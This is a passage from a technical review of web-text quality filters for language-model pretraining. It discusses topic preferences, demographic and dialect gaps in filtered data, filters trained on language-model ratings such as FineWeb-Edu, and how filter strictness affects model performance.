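*Nemotron-CC* (2024), which describes a large dataset built from Common Crawl, compares a DCLM-based classifier with the one from FineWeb-Edu, which was trained on judged labels. In one monthly crawl, only 368 websites were in both classifiers' top 1,000. *Nemotron-CC* therefore combines several classifiers to find more good pages. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, each of the two classifiers agreed only weakly with judgements of quality, although closer agreement would not necessarily make a filter more useful for training.

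### When a topic preference is wanted

A developer might reply that a filter should prefer some topics, because a model may learn more from a page about chemistry than from an equally well-written page about house cleaning. On this view, the topic preferences that *AboutMe* found in filters are useful.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence for this reply in *Organize the Web*. They sorted a cleaned web corpus into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials, academic writing and comment sections. They then searched for a mixture of topics and formats that would help models on MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations.

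Models with a billion parameters averaged 51.6% on nine tests when trained on a random sample of the corpus. With the better mixture, they averaged 54.6%, without a quality filter to choose pages within each category. The FineWeb-Edu filter achieved 54.2% without a chosen mixture, and DCLM's filter reached 55.1%.

Wettig and colleagues next measured how much of each filter's benefit came from its preference for certain topics and formats. They counted the pages that the filter kept in each category, then trained a model on random pages in the same proportions. For FineWeb-Edu, this recovered 84% of the filter's improvement over the random sample. For DCLM, whose filter uses a reference corpus, it recovered only 35%. Much of the DCLM filter's benefit must therefore come from which pages it selects within each category. Wettig and colleagues suggest that spelling or factual errors might matter,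 but they did not test this.

So a topic preference can help, but the best one depends on the model's purpose. For MMLU, the search favoured science and technology, history and health. For HellaSwag, it favoured home and hobbies, fashion and beauty, and especially tutorials. Several classifiers in *AboutMe* removed sites about homes and fashion at some of the highest rates. A developer who chose Wikipedia or Reddit links as a reference corpus because of the prose would also have selected against topics that help with everyday common sense.

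Developers can avoid this by choosing the mixture directly and using the filter only to rank pages within each category. When Wettig and colleagues did this, the average rose from 54.2% to 56.2% for FineWeb-Edu and from 55.1% to 56.1% for DCLM. The models were small, and some of the differences may be due to chance, but the method at least makes the choice of topics explicit.

The reply greatly weakens some earlier findings. A developer may reasonably want more election coverage than restaurant reviews, or less poetry than non-fiction, so the low scores for prize-winning poems and plays are weak evidence of a fault in the filter. The penalty for first-person writing could also be deliberate if the model is meant for formal documents, but that is unlikely if it is meant for conversation.

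It does not explain the OpenOrca result, since the classifier favoured short pages only because the reference corpus happened to contain short texts. Nor does it explain why examiners' grades made so little difference among essays on the same question. It also has little bearing on the news comparison, since both groups of articles came from news outlets. A developer who decides how much news to include must still choose which articles to keep, and the reconstructed GPT-3 filter barely helped distinguish reliable outlets from unreliable ones.

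## Whose writing the filters remove

Topic, style and length vary with who is writing, so a filter that uses only a page's text can still keep more pages from some groups of people than from others. A *raw gap* is a difference between two groups in the share of pages kept or in the average score. A *within-topic gap* is the difference that remains when comparing pages on the same topic. The *loss of good text* is the share of a group's good pages that the filter discards, and measuring it requires someone to judge which pages are good.

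Suppose a filter keeps 40% of news pages and 10% of shop pages, whoever wrote them. News makes up 60% of the pages from cities and 20% of the pages from rural areas, and shop pages make up the rest. The filter then keeps 28% of the city pages and 16% of the rural ones. The raw gap is 12 percentage points, but the filter keeps city and rural pages on the same topic at the same rate.

These keep rates do not show how much good rural writing the filter discards. If 30% of news pages and 10% of shop pages are good, the filter keeps enough pages on each topic to include all the good ones and might discard none. If half of all pages are good and the filter picks at random within each topic, it discards 84% of the good rural pages and 72% of the good city pages. Groups with equal keep rates can also lose different shares of their good pages, because a group with more good pages than the filter keeps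 from it must lose some of them.

None of the main studies compares how much good text the filters remove from each group. Most report raw gaps between groups, and *AboutMe* also makes some comparisons within topics.

### School newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues expected the reconstructed GPT-3 filter to favour newspapers from schools in wealthy, educated and urban areas, because such schools have more resources. To test this, they averaged the filter's scores for each newspaper's articles, matched 968 high schools to official data on each school and its surroundings, and ran a regression like the one for opinion pieces. The table shows the statistically significant results.

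| Feature | Change in average score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 |
| All local adults have a degree instead of none | +5.9 |
| Local home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public instead of private school | +1.5 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. The estimates give an average score of about 0.36 for a public school with 2,000 students and 16 students per teacher in a fully urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000. The average is about 0.22 for a public school with the same student-teacher ratio but 250 students in a fully rural county, where 15% of local adults have degrees and the median home costs $100,000. Under GPT-3's random rule, an article scoring 0.36 has a 1.2% chance of survival, compared with 0.6% for one scoring 0.22.

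Together, the features explain 14% of the variation between newspapers' average scores. They would explain a smaller share of the variation between individual articles, because articles within the same newspaper also differ.

The effects of features that tend to occur together are hard to separate. When Gururangan and colleagues added the racial makeup of each school, the shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect, the share of Asian students had a positive effect, and home values were no longer significant. When they instead added the Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote, newspapers in more Republican counties scored lower, and neither rural location nor home values remained significant. Education and school size stayed significant in both versions. The data alone do not settle which model is right, and the researchers preferred the one without votes because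 they found wealth and geography a more plausible influence on students' writing than their parents' politics.

The regression adjusts for other features of the school and its area, but not for the articles' topics. If urban newspapers cover national politics more often and rural ones publish more student profiles, much of the gap could come from how the filter scores those topics. Nobody graded the articles for quality either. Schools with more money may publish better journalism, in which case some of the gap would reflect that difference.

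The sample also leaves out schools at both extremes of wealth. It includes only schools that used a particular website template, which the poorest schools may not have been able to afford and the richest may not have needed. The regression excludes areas where the median home costs $1 million or more. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the same trends would continue among the missing schools.

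### Occupations

In *AboutMe*, Lucy and colleagues searched individuals' descriptions of themselves for roles such as "designer" or "mother", and analysed the 780 that appeared on at least 1,000 websites. For each of the four classifiers, the table shows two of the roles with the largest share of pages in the top tenth of scores and two with the largest share in the bottom tenth. If scores were unrelated to role, every figure would be 10%.

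| Reference corpus | Most often in the top tenth | Most often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 mixture | Correspondent (38%), game developer (37%) | Home inspector (33%), realtor (24%) |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developer (43%), game designer (39%) | Home inspector (31%), residential specialist (27%) |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondent (32%), mayor (30%) | Quilter (25%), home inspector (24%) |
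| Wikipedia | Laureate (35%), soprano (33%) | Wedding planner (21%), home inspector (20%) |

These gaps are unadjusted, and they largely reflect which topics the classifiers rank highly. The Wikipedia classifier's ten lowest-ranked roles also include "momma", "mama", "mommy" and "mummy", each with 18% to 20% of its pages in the bottom tenth. This might reflect a disadvantage for women, but it might also reflect topic, since people who describe themselves this way may write more about family life. Lucy and colleagues did not study gender or race, because few people state them on such pages and guessing would risk errors.

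All four classifiers and the filter based on Wikipedia perplexity tended to give higher scores to writing by people in more prestigious occupations. The relationship was small but statistically significant. The prestige ratings came from a US survey and covered 59% of the roles. Salary had no significant relationship with the classifiers' scores.

Vocabulary may explain part of the link with prestige. Lucy and colleagues found that pages using more of an occupation's typical words than average scored higher when a classifier already favoured that occupation. For the lowest-scoring occupations, using more of these words did not help and sometimes lowered the score. A software engineer who writes about a holiday may therefore gain less from the filter's preference than one who writes about software.

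### Individuals and organisations

Lucy and colleagues found that individuals' pages scored higher than organisations' pages. They had expected the reverse, because organisations can afford professional writers and editors. With the GPT-3 mixture as the reference corpus, 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organisations' pages scored in the top tenth. If a filter kept only that tenth, 37% of the remaining pages would be by individuals, who ran a quarter of the websites.

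Topic explains some of this preference, since most sites in low-scoring topics such as online shopping belong to businesses. But much of it appears within topics. The table shows the share of the 50 topics in which individuals' pages scored significantly higher on average than organisations' pages.

| Reference corpus | Topics in which individuals scored higher |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 mixture | 92% |
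| Pages linked from Reddit | 86% |
| Wikipedia | 60% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | 32% |

Organisations' pages were also shorter and more repetitive, even among pages on the same topic. Longer pages tend to score higher, so length may account for part of the remaining gap.

This finding suggests that quality filters do not simply favour established institutions. News organisations and universities score well, but a typical organisation's website is more like a furniture shop's, with short product descriptions. A blogger who writes in full paragraphs can easily outscore it, despite the penalty for first-person pronouns in the school newspapers.

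### Websites from Asia

Lucy and colleagues assigned a country to 63% of the websites, based on places their creators mentioned. A manual check suggested that about 91% of these assignments were correct. Several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. The simple rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. CLD2, a program that detects a page's language, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe.

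Topic again explains part of the gap. About 29% of East Asian websites were about equipment and production, a topic that tended to score low. When the researchers controlled for topic, length and other features, all four language-detection programs still gave Asian websites the lowest scores of any continent. The researchers draw this conclusion only for those programs. The quality classifiers responded more strongly to topic, so their low scores for Asian websites are weaker evidence that they score pages on the same subject differently by region.

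The study found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its gross domestic product (GDP). This does not contradict the school newspaper results, which concern differences within one country. In addition, total GDP measures the size of an economy, not how well off its people are. India, for example, has a large GDP but many poor people.

### African American Language

African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many African Americans speak, has its own consistent grammar. In "He be driving", for example, "be" marks a habit. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) compared how 16 filters score AAL and White Mainstream English, the variety that American schools and newspapers usually treat as standard. The filters included DCLM's classifier, versions of the filters for PaLM and *The Pile*, programs that detect English or toxic text, and several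 filters that rely on a language model's ratings.

The researchers searched for examples in RedPajama-v2, a large and lightly filtered web collection, using a program trained on Twitter posts to estimate which language variety a text belongs to. They selected texts rated at least 80% likely to be AAL and an equal number rated at least 80% likely to be White Mainstream English.

Thirteen of the 16 filters gave higher average scores to White Mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that used Wikipedia in their reference corpus. This is surprising, because Wikipedia articles are mostly in White Mainstream English. Using Wikipedia cannot be the whole explanation, since at least two of the 13 filters also used it, along with other text. Topic is another possible reason, because many of the texts the program labels as AAL mention musicians, and the Wikipedia classifier in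 *AboutMe* favoured pages about music.

The researchers did not match the two sets of texts by topic or adjust the gap for length. The supposed AAL texts were about a third shorter on average, which could also have lowered their scores.

Deas and colleagues also measured how much of several training datasets the program labelled as AAL.

| Dataset | Share of documents labelled as AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
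| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The figures for RedPajama-v2, FineWeb and DCLM are estimates from samples, and the one for RedPajama-v2 has a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points. FineWeb-Edu consists of pages from FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, so the two roughly show the data before and after that filter. The share of documents labelled as AAL in FineWeb-Edu is about a thirtieth of the share in FineWeb. The other datasets differ in too many ways to show the effect of any one filter.

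A blocklist of mostly sexual words also removed a disproportionate share of these texts from C4, an older web dataset. The study's counts imply that the blocklist removed 37% of the documents labelled as AAL, compared with about 8% of all documents.

All these results depend on the program's labels, which are often wrong. Three native speakers of AAL who had studied linguistics or computational linguistics checked about 1,050 texts from C4 that the program had labelled as AAL. They found features of the dialect in only 23% to 45% of the texts, depending on the program's confidence, and the share tended to be lower when the program was more confident. It was 31% or less for texts that the program gave at least a 0.8 probability of being AAL, the range used to test the filters.

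Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. When the annotators did find features of AAL in texts from the filtered version of C4, they thought about half of those texts were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies that imitated the dialect on social media.

If the RedPajama-v2 sample contains similar errors, some of the texts the 13 filters rejected may have been keyword lists rather than AAL. The true gap could also be larger than measured, if the filters reject real AAL more often than the mislabelled texts. The low share of AAL in FineWeb-Edu is similarly ambiguous, since an educational filter would remove keyword lists whatever dialect they resembled.

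A second experiment used more reliable examples of AAL: transcripts of natural speech, along with tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the transcripts than the tweets or lyrics. But the experiment included no matching texts in White Mainstream English, so it does not measure a gap between the dialects. Transcripts of conversations are also rare on the web, and Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect the amount of AAL in a dataset more than filtering does.

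To measure how much good African American Language (AAL) text is lost, people would have to judge which texts are worth keeping. This would probably be difficult, because the annotators largely agreed about which texts contained features of AAL but hardly at all about which would be appropriate for a language model to produce. A language model used as the judge might be prejudiced against the dialect, as earlier research has found in trained models.

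### Being mentioned and being the author

Harm filters look for toxic, hateful or sexual text, and studies of them usually count which people a text mentions. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) found that the blocklist from C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied sentences flagged by at least one of four harm filters. The same blocklist had flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The in-sample figures were 61% for women, 47% for men and 99% for Central Americans. None of the other three filters showed all of these gaps. Because the sample included only flagged sentences, these percentages do not show what share of all mentions the blocklist would remove. Two annotators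 who read 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also trained two quality classifiers similar to GPT-3's, and both removed more mentions of men than of women. The classifier that used OpenWebText as its reference corpus removed 45% of mentions of Western men and 33% of mentions of Western women. The one that used Wikipedia removed 15% and 13%. The gap was similar or larger for people the study classified as post-colonial, a group that includes ethnic minorities in Western countries.

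These results measure who is mentioned in the removed text, not who wrote it, so they do not show that quality filters favour women's writing. A woman's report on a men's football match may mention 22 men and no women, so removing it would count as a loss of 22 mentions of men. The study also counted only people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, so it left out most people who write web pages. The studies of harm filters likewise show who is mentioned less after filtering, which matters for how a model describes those people, but not whose writing was removed.

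### Non-native writers and other languages

Evidence about non-native writers of English is mostly indirect. In *AboutMe*, regions with lower scores from the language-detection programs also had more paragraphs classified as not English. Lucy and colleagues read some of these paragraphs and found two causes. The programs sometimes misclassified English text that contained foreign names of people, products or places. Other pages mixed languages or included translations. A business in Taipei that adds a Chinese summary to its English page could therefore have the whole page removed before a quality classifier scores it. But location is only a rough guide to a writer's first language, and many people in Asia write English fluently.

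The essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language are the only text in these studies that clearly comes from non-native writers. Because they are graded, they are also the closest available evidence about the good text that filters remove. The regression by Gururangan and colleagues implies that even essays with high grades had average filter scores of about 0.24 or less on every question except the one about advertisements, which is seven of the eight. Under GPT-3's random rule, an essay with a score of 0.24 has a 0.6% chance of being kept.

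So a filter like GPT-3's would discard most of these essays, although examiners thought they were good. This does not show that the filter treats non-native writers worse than others, because the question affected the filter's score far more than the grade did, and native speakers might score just as low on the same questions. To find out, researchers could collect native speakers' essays on the same eight questions and compare the scores of native and non-native essays with equal grades.

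All these studies examine English text, and a limited literature search found no similar comparison for another language. Filters such as those of Messmer and colleagues score each language's pages separately, so any gap would be between people who write the same language. For instance, Spanish speakers in Spain and Mexico use some different words and expressions. If most of the Spanish text in a reference corpus came from Spain, good pages from Mexico would have a lower labelling propensity and could score lower than equally good pages from Spain.

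## Filters trained on judgements instead of sources

A developer who uses judged labels doesn't need a reference corpus, which could favour Spanish pages from Spain over equally good ones from Mexico. Using judged labels removes the PU problem in its original form, but the preferences of the person or model that rates the pages can bias the filter in much the same way.

### How FineWeb-Edu selects pages

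Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known filter of this kind in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They started from FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token web dataset they had already cleaned with simple rules. They drew 460,000 random pages from one of FineWeb's crawls and had Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, rate each page's educational value from 0 to 5.

Under the prompt, Llama scores each page by adding up points. A page gets one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements, and a second if it deals with education but is superficial or disorganised. The third is for coherent text that introduces key concepts from school curricula. The fourth is for pages like a textbook chapter, with a "clear and consistent writing style", and the fifth is for outstanding teaching material. Penedo and colleagues aimed the prompt at primary and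 middle school level so that Llama would not favour highly technical pages, such as summaries of research papers.

They then trained a much smaller model on 410,000 of these ratings. An existing network turns each page into an embedding, and a linear regression predicts the rating from it. The filter rounds the prediction to a whole number and keeps pages with a 3 or more, so a prediction just above 2.5 is enough. Penedo and colleagues chose this cutoff because it best balanced performance on knowledge and reasoning tests with performance on other tests. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU hours, and the filter kept 1.3 trillion tokens, just under 9% of the dataset.

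On the other 50,000 rated pages, the small model reached an F1 score of 82% at the cutoff, measured against Llama's ratings rather than people's. If precision and recall were both 82%, then Llama's ratings would have excluded 18% of the pages that the small model kept, and the small model would have discarded 18% of the pages that Llama's ratings would have kept.

### What judged labels solve

Llama rated every page in the training sample, so a low rating reflects the page itself and not just its source. The negatives contain no unexamined good pages, so the developer doesn't have to correct for false-negative contamination. The developer also doesn't need the SCAR assumption, because a random sample contains each kind of page in proportion to its share of the pool. The share of sampled pages rated 3 or more directly estimates π, and the developer can use the ratings to calculate how many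 good pages the filter discards.

But all this assumes that a good page is one that Llama would rate 3 or more. Suppose the developer has a different standard, and p is the chance that a page with features x is good by that standard. Let a(x) be the chance that the rater passes a good page with those features, and b(x) the chance that it passes a bad one. An ideal classifier then learns

P(pass | x) = a(x) · p + b(x) · (1 − p)

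a(x) has a similar role to the labelling propensity e(x) with source labels, where the ranking follows e(x) · p. In the earlier example, 40% of formal pages and 50% of informal pages were good. Suppose the rater passes 90% of good formal pages and 30% of bad ones, but only 60% of good informal pages and 10% of bad ones. It passes 54% of formal pages and 35% of informal ones overall, so the classifier ranks formal pages first even though they are less likely to be good.

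Judged labels still have two advantages over source labels. A rater can give a good recipe some credit, whereas a reference corpus of only encyclopedia articles contains no recipes. A developer can also measure the rater's bias by asking people to rate some of the same pages, but cannot determine the propensity from the two samples used for source labels.

### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

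Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested whether style alone affects the predicted ratings. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia. They instructed it to keep all facts, names and dates, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two related classifiers from *Nemotron-CC*, known as Mixtral and Nemotron.

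| Classifier | Average score before | Average score after | Pages scoring 2 or less that passed the cutoff of 3 after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

According to the paper's abstract, FineWeb-Edu's classifier would reverse its decision on about 7% of documents, but the detailed results give 6%. Either figure is large for a filter that normally keeps less than a tenth of the text. In a further test on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, rewriting raised FineWeb-Edu's average score in every area.

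The rewriting also changed some of the content. In one of the three examples Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz print, a customer reviewing chocolate tea mentions using a teaspoon. The new version calls it a "level teaspoon", though the customer said only that it wasn't "heaping". In another, an advertisement for a lesson on binary code gains a closing sentence that recommends it to teachers, and its score falls slightly, from 4.17 to 4.15. These additions are small, but the paper reports no check of how often the rewriting added or lost information across the 100,000 pages.

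Some of the increase may be justified under FineWeb-Edu's own rules. The prompt awards points for coherence, so a rewrite that tidies up a muddled page should raise its rating. This does not justify the result for the tea review, whose score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, enough to pass. Changing the review from first to third person added no school curriculum material.

The paper does not compare its Wikipedia-style rewrites with clear but informal rewrites of the same pages by the same model, which would help separate the effect of Wikipedia's style from that of general tidying. If both versions raised the classifiers' scores equally, the increase would come from clarity rather than resemblance to an encyclopedia. The paper also tests only filters trained on judged labels, so it cannot show whether a filter trained on Wikipedia itself would respond more strongly.

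### Errors by the rater and by the small model

A filter's bias may come from the rater's scores or from the filter's own errors. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to rate 100 pages with FineWeb-Edu's instructions, three students to a page. Their ratings averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, which suggests that the rater's scores are too high. But the researchers picked the pages from those whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

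The students may also have read the instructions differently. Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) gave people the same instructions in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, and some untrained raters in a pilot partly misunderstood the task. After training, at least two of the three raters agreed on 78.5% of the pages.

If a rater scores every page too high by the same amount, a filter that keeps a fixed share of the pool still selects the same pages, but a filter with a fixed cutoff can keep many more. In the Romanian filter described in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea, 2026), 3.9 million documents scored at least 3.5 but only 1.0 million scored at least 4. Adding half a point to every score would therefore have nearly quadrupled the number of documents that passed a cutoff of 4.

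Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFILTERING*, do without a small model. They compute an embedding for each document, splitting the longest into chunks, and arrange the results in a tree in which large clusters divide into smaller and smaller ones. The method works down from the top:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rates a random sample of up to 100 chunks from a cluster.
2. If the average rating is high enough, the method keeps the whole cluster. If it is low enough, the method discards the whole cluster.
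3. If the average falls in between, the method moves on to the smaller clusters inside it and repeats the process.

With one of their two prompts, the upper limit was an average rating of 3 out of 5 and the lower limit was 1. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove a guarantee for this procedure. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average rating of everything the method keeps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

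upper limit − √(log(1.3K/δ) / N)

K is the number of clusters in the final division and N is the number of samples rated in each. If N is 100, K is 1,000 and δ is 0.05, the subtracted term is 0.32, so an upper limit of 0.6 guarantees only that the average is at least 0.28. The actual average is likely much closer to the limit, because the guarantee covers the worst case.

The method replaces the small model's errors with errors from judging pages by cluster. A good page among poor neighbours is discarded with them, even though the rater might have rated it highly. Wettig and colleagues found that clusters based on embeddings mainly follow topic, so a tree of this kind could accept or reject much of a topic at once. The method may also need far more ratings. Busa-Fekete and colleagues rated under 10% of the chunks. C4 has 394 million chunks, so rating it at that rate could take up to 39 million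 ratings, compared with 460,000 for FineWeb-Edu. They compared models trained on their selection with models trained on FineWeb-Edu's, but call the result inconclusive because the two filters used different raters.

### More than one judge

Ali and colleagues combine ratings from three language models to reduce the influence of any one model. They began with 511 English pages that people had rated for educational value and machine-translated them into 35 European languages. They then tested which language models ranked the pages most like the human raters, and chose versions of Gemma, Mistral and Llama. Each model rated up to 500,000 web pages per language, and the team trained small models to reproduce each larger model's ratings.

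A page has to rank above the 60th or 70th percentile for all three small models. The team used percentiles because Gemma gives higher ratings than Mistral, and Mistral gives higher ratings than Llama, so a score of 3 means something different from each rater.

On average, the small models' rankings agreed with the human ratings slightly better than the large models' did. Training a small model on a large model's ratings therefore did little harm, at least in this design. FineWeb-Edu uses a different small model, whose errors could still matter.

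Requiring agreement removes mistakes that only one rater makes, but not preferences that all three share. Their rankings of web pages correlated above 0.87, so the second and third raters add limited information. If all three score textbook prose higher, the filter will too. Every test page was translated from English, so the human ratings cannot show how the raters treat writing that is typical of a particular language.

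### More than one standard

FineWeb-Edu's target is narrow, and a perfectly accurate rater would not widen it. Penedo and colleagues compared 50,000 documents from before the filter with 50,000 from after it, and found that the filter strongly favoured topics such as education and history and reduced business, entertainment and travel. According to *Predictive Data Selection* (2025), FineWeb-Edu's filter favours sites such as Britannica and Phys.org, while DCLM's favours question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes mixing the two datasets for a small open model, with 60% from FineWeb-Edu and 40% from DCLM.

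A different prompt can broaden the range of text that scores well. The second prompt used by Busa-Fekete and colleagues gives 40% of the weight to language, 40% to knowledge and 20% to safety and reliability. Children's stories and informative product descriptions count as valuable under this prompt, but most would score low under FineWeb-Edu's.

Another option is to rate several qualities separately. *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to compare pairs of texts on writing style, facts, educational value and the expertise needed to understand them. The researchers chose comparisons because they were more reliable than rating texts one at a time. On ten documents that the researchers had ranked by style, the model's rank correlation with them was 0.79 when it compared pairs and 0.61 when it rated each text alone. The four sets of judgements were not strongly correlated,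 so a single overall rating would have hidden differences between them.

They convert the comparisons into a score s for each text, so that the chance of preferring text B to text A is 1/(1 + e^−(s_B − s_A)). They then draw documents at random with weights of e^(s/τ) instead of applying a cutoff. The parameter τ controls how strict the selection is. With τ = 2, a text that scores one point higher has 1.65 times the weight. Lower-scoring kinds of writing therefore become rarer but don't disappear.

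Negoiță and colleagues also give each page several labels. Their small model predicts educational value, the education level a reader needs, and one of the 24 topics and one of the 24 formats from *Organize the Web*. They keep pages that score 3.5 or more for educational value, and use the other labels only to describe what the filter has done.

Food and dining made up similar shares of the Romanian and English web text before filtering, but the Romanian filter increased that share and the English filter reduced it. The Romanian selection also had noticeably less science, mathematics and technology than the English one. Both filters used the same five-point scale, so the scale alone does not determine what is selected. The raters and the web pages both differed, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

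The human check on the Romanian rater was small. One student labelled the test set of 100 texts, but half of these were translations from FineWeb-Edu that kept its classifier's educational scores. The test therefore partly measured agreement with that classifier.

### Do judged labels reduce the gaps between groups?

The existing evidence gives little reason to assume so. Deas and colleagues tested filters on African American Language, including FineWeb-Edu's classifier, QuRating and another filter based on a language model's ratings. Three filters did not favour White Mainstream English, but two of those had Wikipedia in their reference corpus, so at most one of the three used judged labels. The comparison has the weaknesses described earlier, and the filters differed in more than their labels.

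Penedo and colleagues report a related result. They trained models on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu and measured their perplexity on two sets of tweets.

| Tweets | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 247 | 575 |
| White English | 99 | 192 |

Educational filtering made both sets of tweets harder to predict, as expected, since few tweets are educational. Perplexity rose more for the African American tweets (by a factor of 2.3) than for the others (2.0), so the relative gap widened. This is consistent with the very low share of African American Language that Deas and colleagues measured in FineWeb-Edu. Neither result shows whether a filter trained on source labels would have done better or worse.

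*QuRating* also applies its ratings to the websites from *AboutMe*. The topics and social roles that benefited depended on which quality the researchers selected for, and keeping only the top-rated pages made the gaps larger. A developer can therefore change who benefits by asking the rater a different question, which is easier than finding a new reference corpus.

A fair test would train two filters on the same pool, with the same features and keep rate, and change only the labels. People from the affected groups would judge a random sample of pages without seeing the filters' scores, and the researchers would compare the share of each group's good pages that each filter discards. A limited literature search found no study that does all of this. *AboutMe* supplies much of the material, but it lacks human judgements of which pages are good.

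## What filtering does to model performance

Developers judge a filter mainly by the benchmark scores of models trained on the text it selects. Experiments have cast doubt on whether stricter filters give better models, and on whether those models get better at predicting the reference corpus. Both would be expected under the usual explanation for higher scores, which is that the filter finds more text like the reference corpus. Developers would use such text for all of pretraining if they had enough of it.

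### Gains, then losses

Leo Gao tested the first prediction in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021). He used GPT-3's random rule with a fastText classifier trained to tell OpenWebText2 from unfiltered Common Crawl. He varied the rule's exponent to make six training sets, discarding between 41% and 93% of the documents. Each set contained 40 gigabytes, so stricter filtering required more raw text. He then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each set and tested it on 13 tasks.

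Average accuracy rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. Some tasks showed no clear trend, but most of the others had the same rise and fall, with peaks at different levels of filtering. On almost every task, the strictest filter did not give the best model. OpenAI discarded about 98.7% of its text for GPT-3, a larger share than Gao discarded in any of these tests. Gao's error bars reflect only the limited number of test questions, not variation between training runs, so the exact position of each peak is uncertain.

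Gao attributes the decline to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimise for it. A page's quality score also rises when it shares superficial features with the reference corpus, and a strict filter relies more on those features because it is choosing among decent pages. PU theory predicts the same effect when some positive examples are more likely to be labelled than others.

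To check his explanation, Gao trained a second classifier to distinguish a collection of books from OpenWebText and used it to measure how book-like each filtered set was. The measure stayed about level until the filter discarded around 60% of documents, then fell sharply. It should have risen as junk was removed if the filter favoured good writing in general. A similar measure for abstracts of medical papers began to fall even earlier. Both declines came before the drops in accuracy on the related tasks of predicting the last word of passages from novels and answering questions about medical research.

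The check supports Gao's explanation but does not prove it. His second classifier used OpenWebText as its negative class, and the filter selects text that resembles OpenWebText2. When news articles replace junk, this classifier's average score for book-likeness can fall even if the number of book-like pages stays the same.

### Better test scores, worse predictions

Nait Saada and colleagues tested the second prediction. They filtered RedPajama-V2 with logistic regression on embeddings of 384 numbers, then trained models with 350 million parameters on 8 billion tokens. They used only keep rates that left enough text to train without repeating any. Their reference corpora were OpenOrca, DCLM's mixture of instructions and Reddit explanations, KnowledgePile, a collection of mathematical web pages, and the questions from ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science.

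The models generally answered more ARC-Easy questions correctly as the keep rate fell. The exception was the mathematical reference corpus, where the strictest filter lowered accuracy, probably because it selected pages that were too specialised.

The researchers also measured each model's loss on the reference corpus, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. As the filter became stricter, the loss first fell and then rose for every reference corpus except ARC-Easy. When the reference corpus was OpenOrca or KnowledgePile, models trained on the strictest selections predicted it worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

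For a model that has learned the filtered text perfectly, this loss has two parts:

loss on reference corpus = H(reference) + KL(reference ‖ filtered text)

H is the entropy of the reference corpus, which measures how unpredictable its text is and does not depend on the filter. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the filtered text represents the reference corpus. A rising loss therefore suggests that the filtered text is becoming less like the reference corpus, although real models do not learn perfectly.

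An invented example shows how this can happen. The last two columns give the make-up of the filtered text at two keep rates.

| Kind of page | Pool | Reference corpus | Likelihood ratio | Keep 40% | Keep 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked answers | 2% | 20% | 10 | 5% | 20% |
| Explanations | 8% | 40% | 5 | 20% | 80% |
| Conversations | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 75% | 0% |
| Junk | 60% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

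At a keep rate of 40%, the filter removes only junk, and the divergence from the reference corpus falls from 1.22 to 0.30. At 10%, it also removes every conversation, although conversations make up 40% of the reference corpus. The divergence is then infinite, because a model that had perfectly learned the filtered text would assign conversations zero probability. Real models generalise somewhat, so their loss rises but stays finite.

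Nait Saada and colleagues describe this as an implicit filtering of the reference corpus. If τ is the likelihood ratio at the cutoff, the distribution of the filtered text is

p_filtered(x) = w(x) · p_ref(x)

where the weight w(x) is proportional to 1/r(x) for pages with r(x) ≥ τ and is zero for all others. The filtered text therefore leaves out the parts of the reference corpus that look most like the pool. Among the remaining parts, it gives more weight to those with lower ratios. In the example, explanations are twice as common as worked answers in the reference corpus but four times as common in the strictly filtered text.

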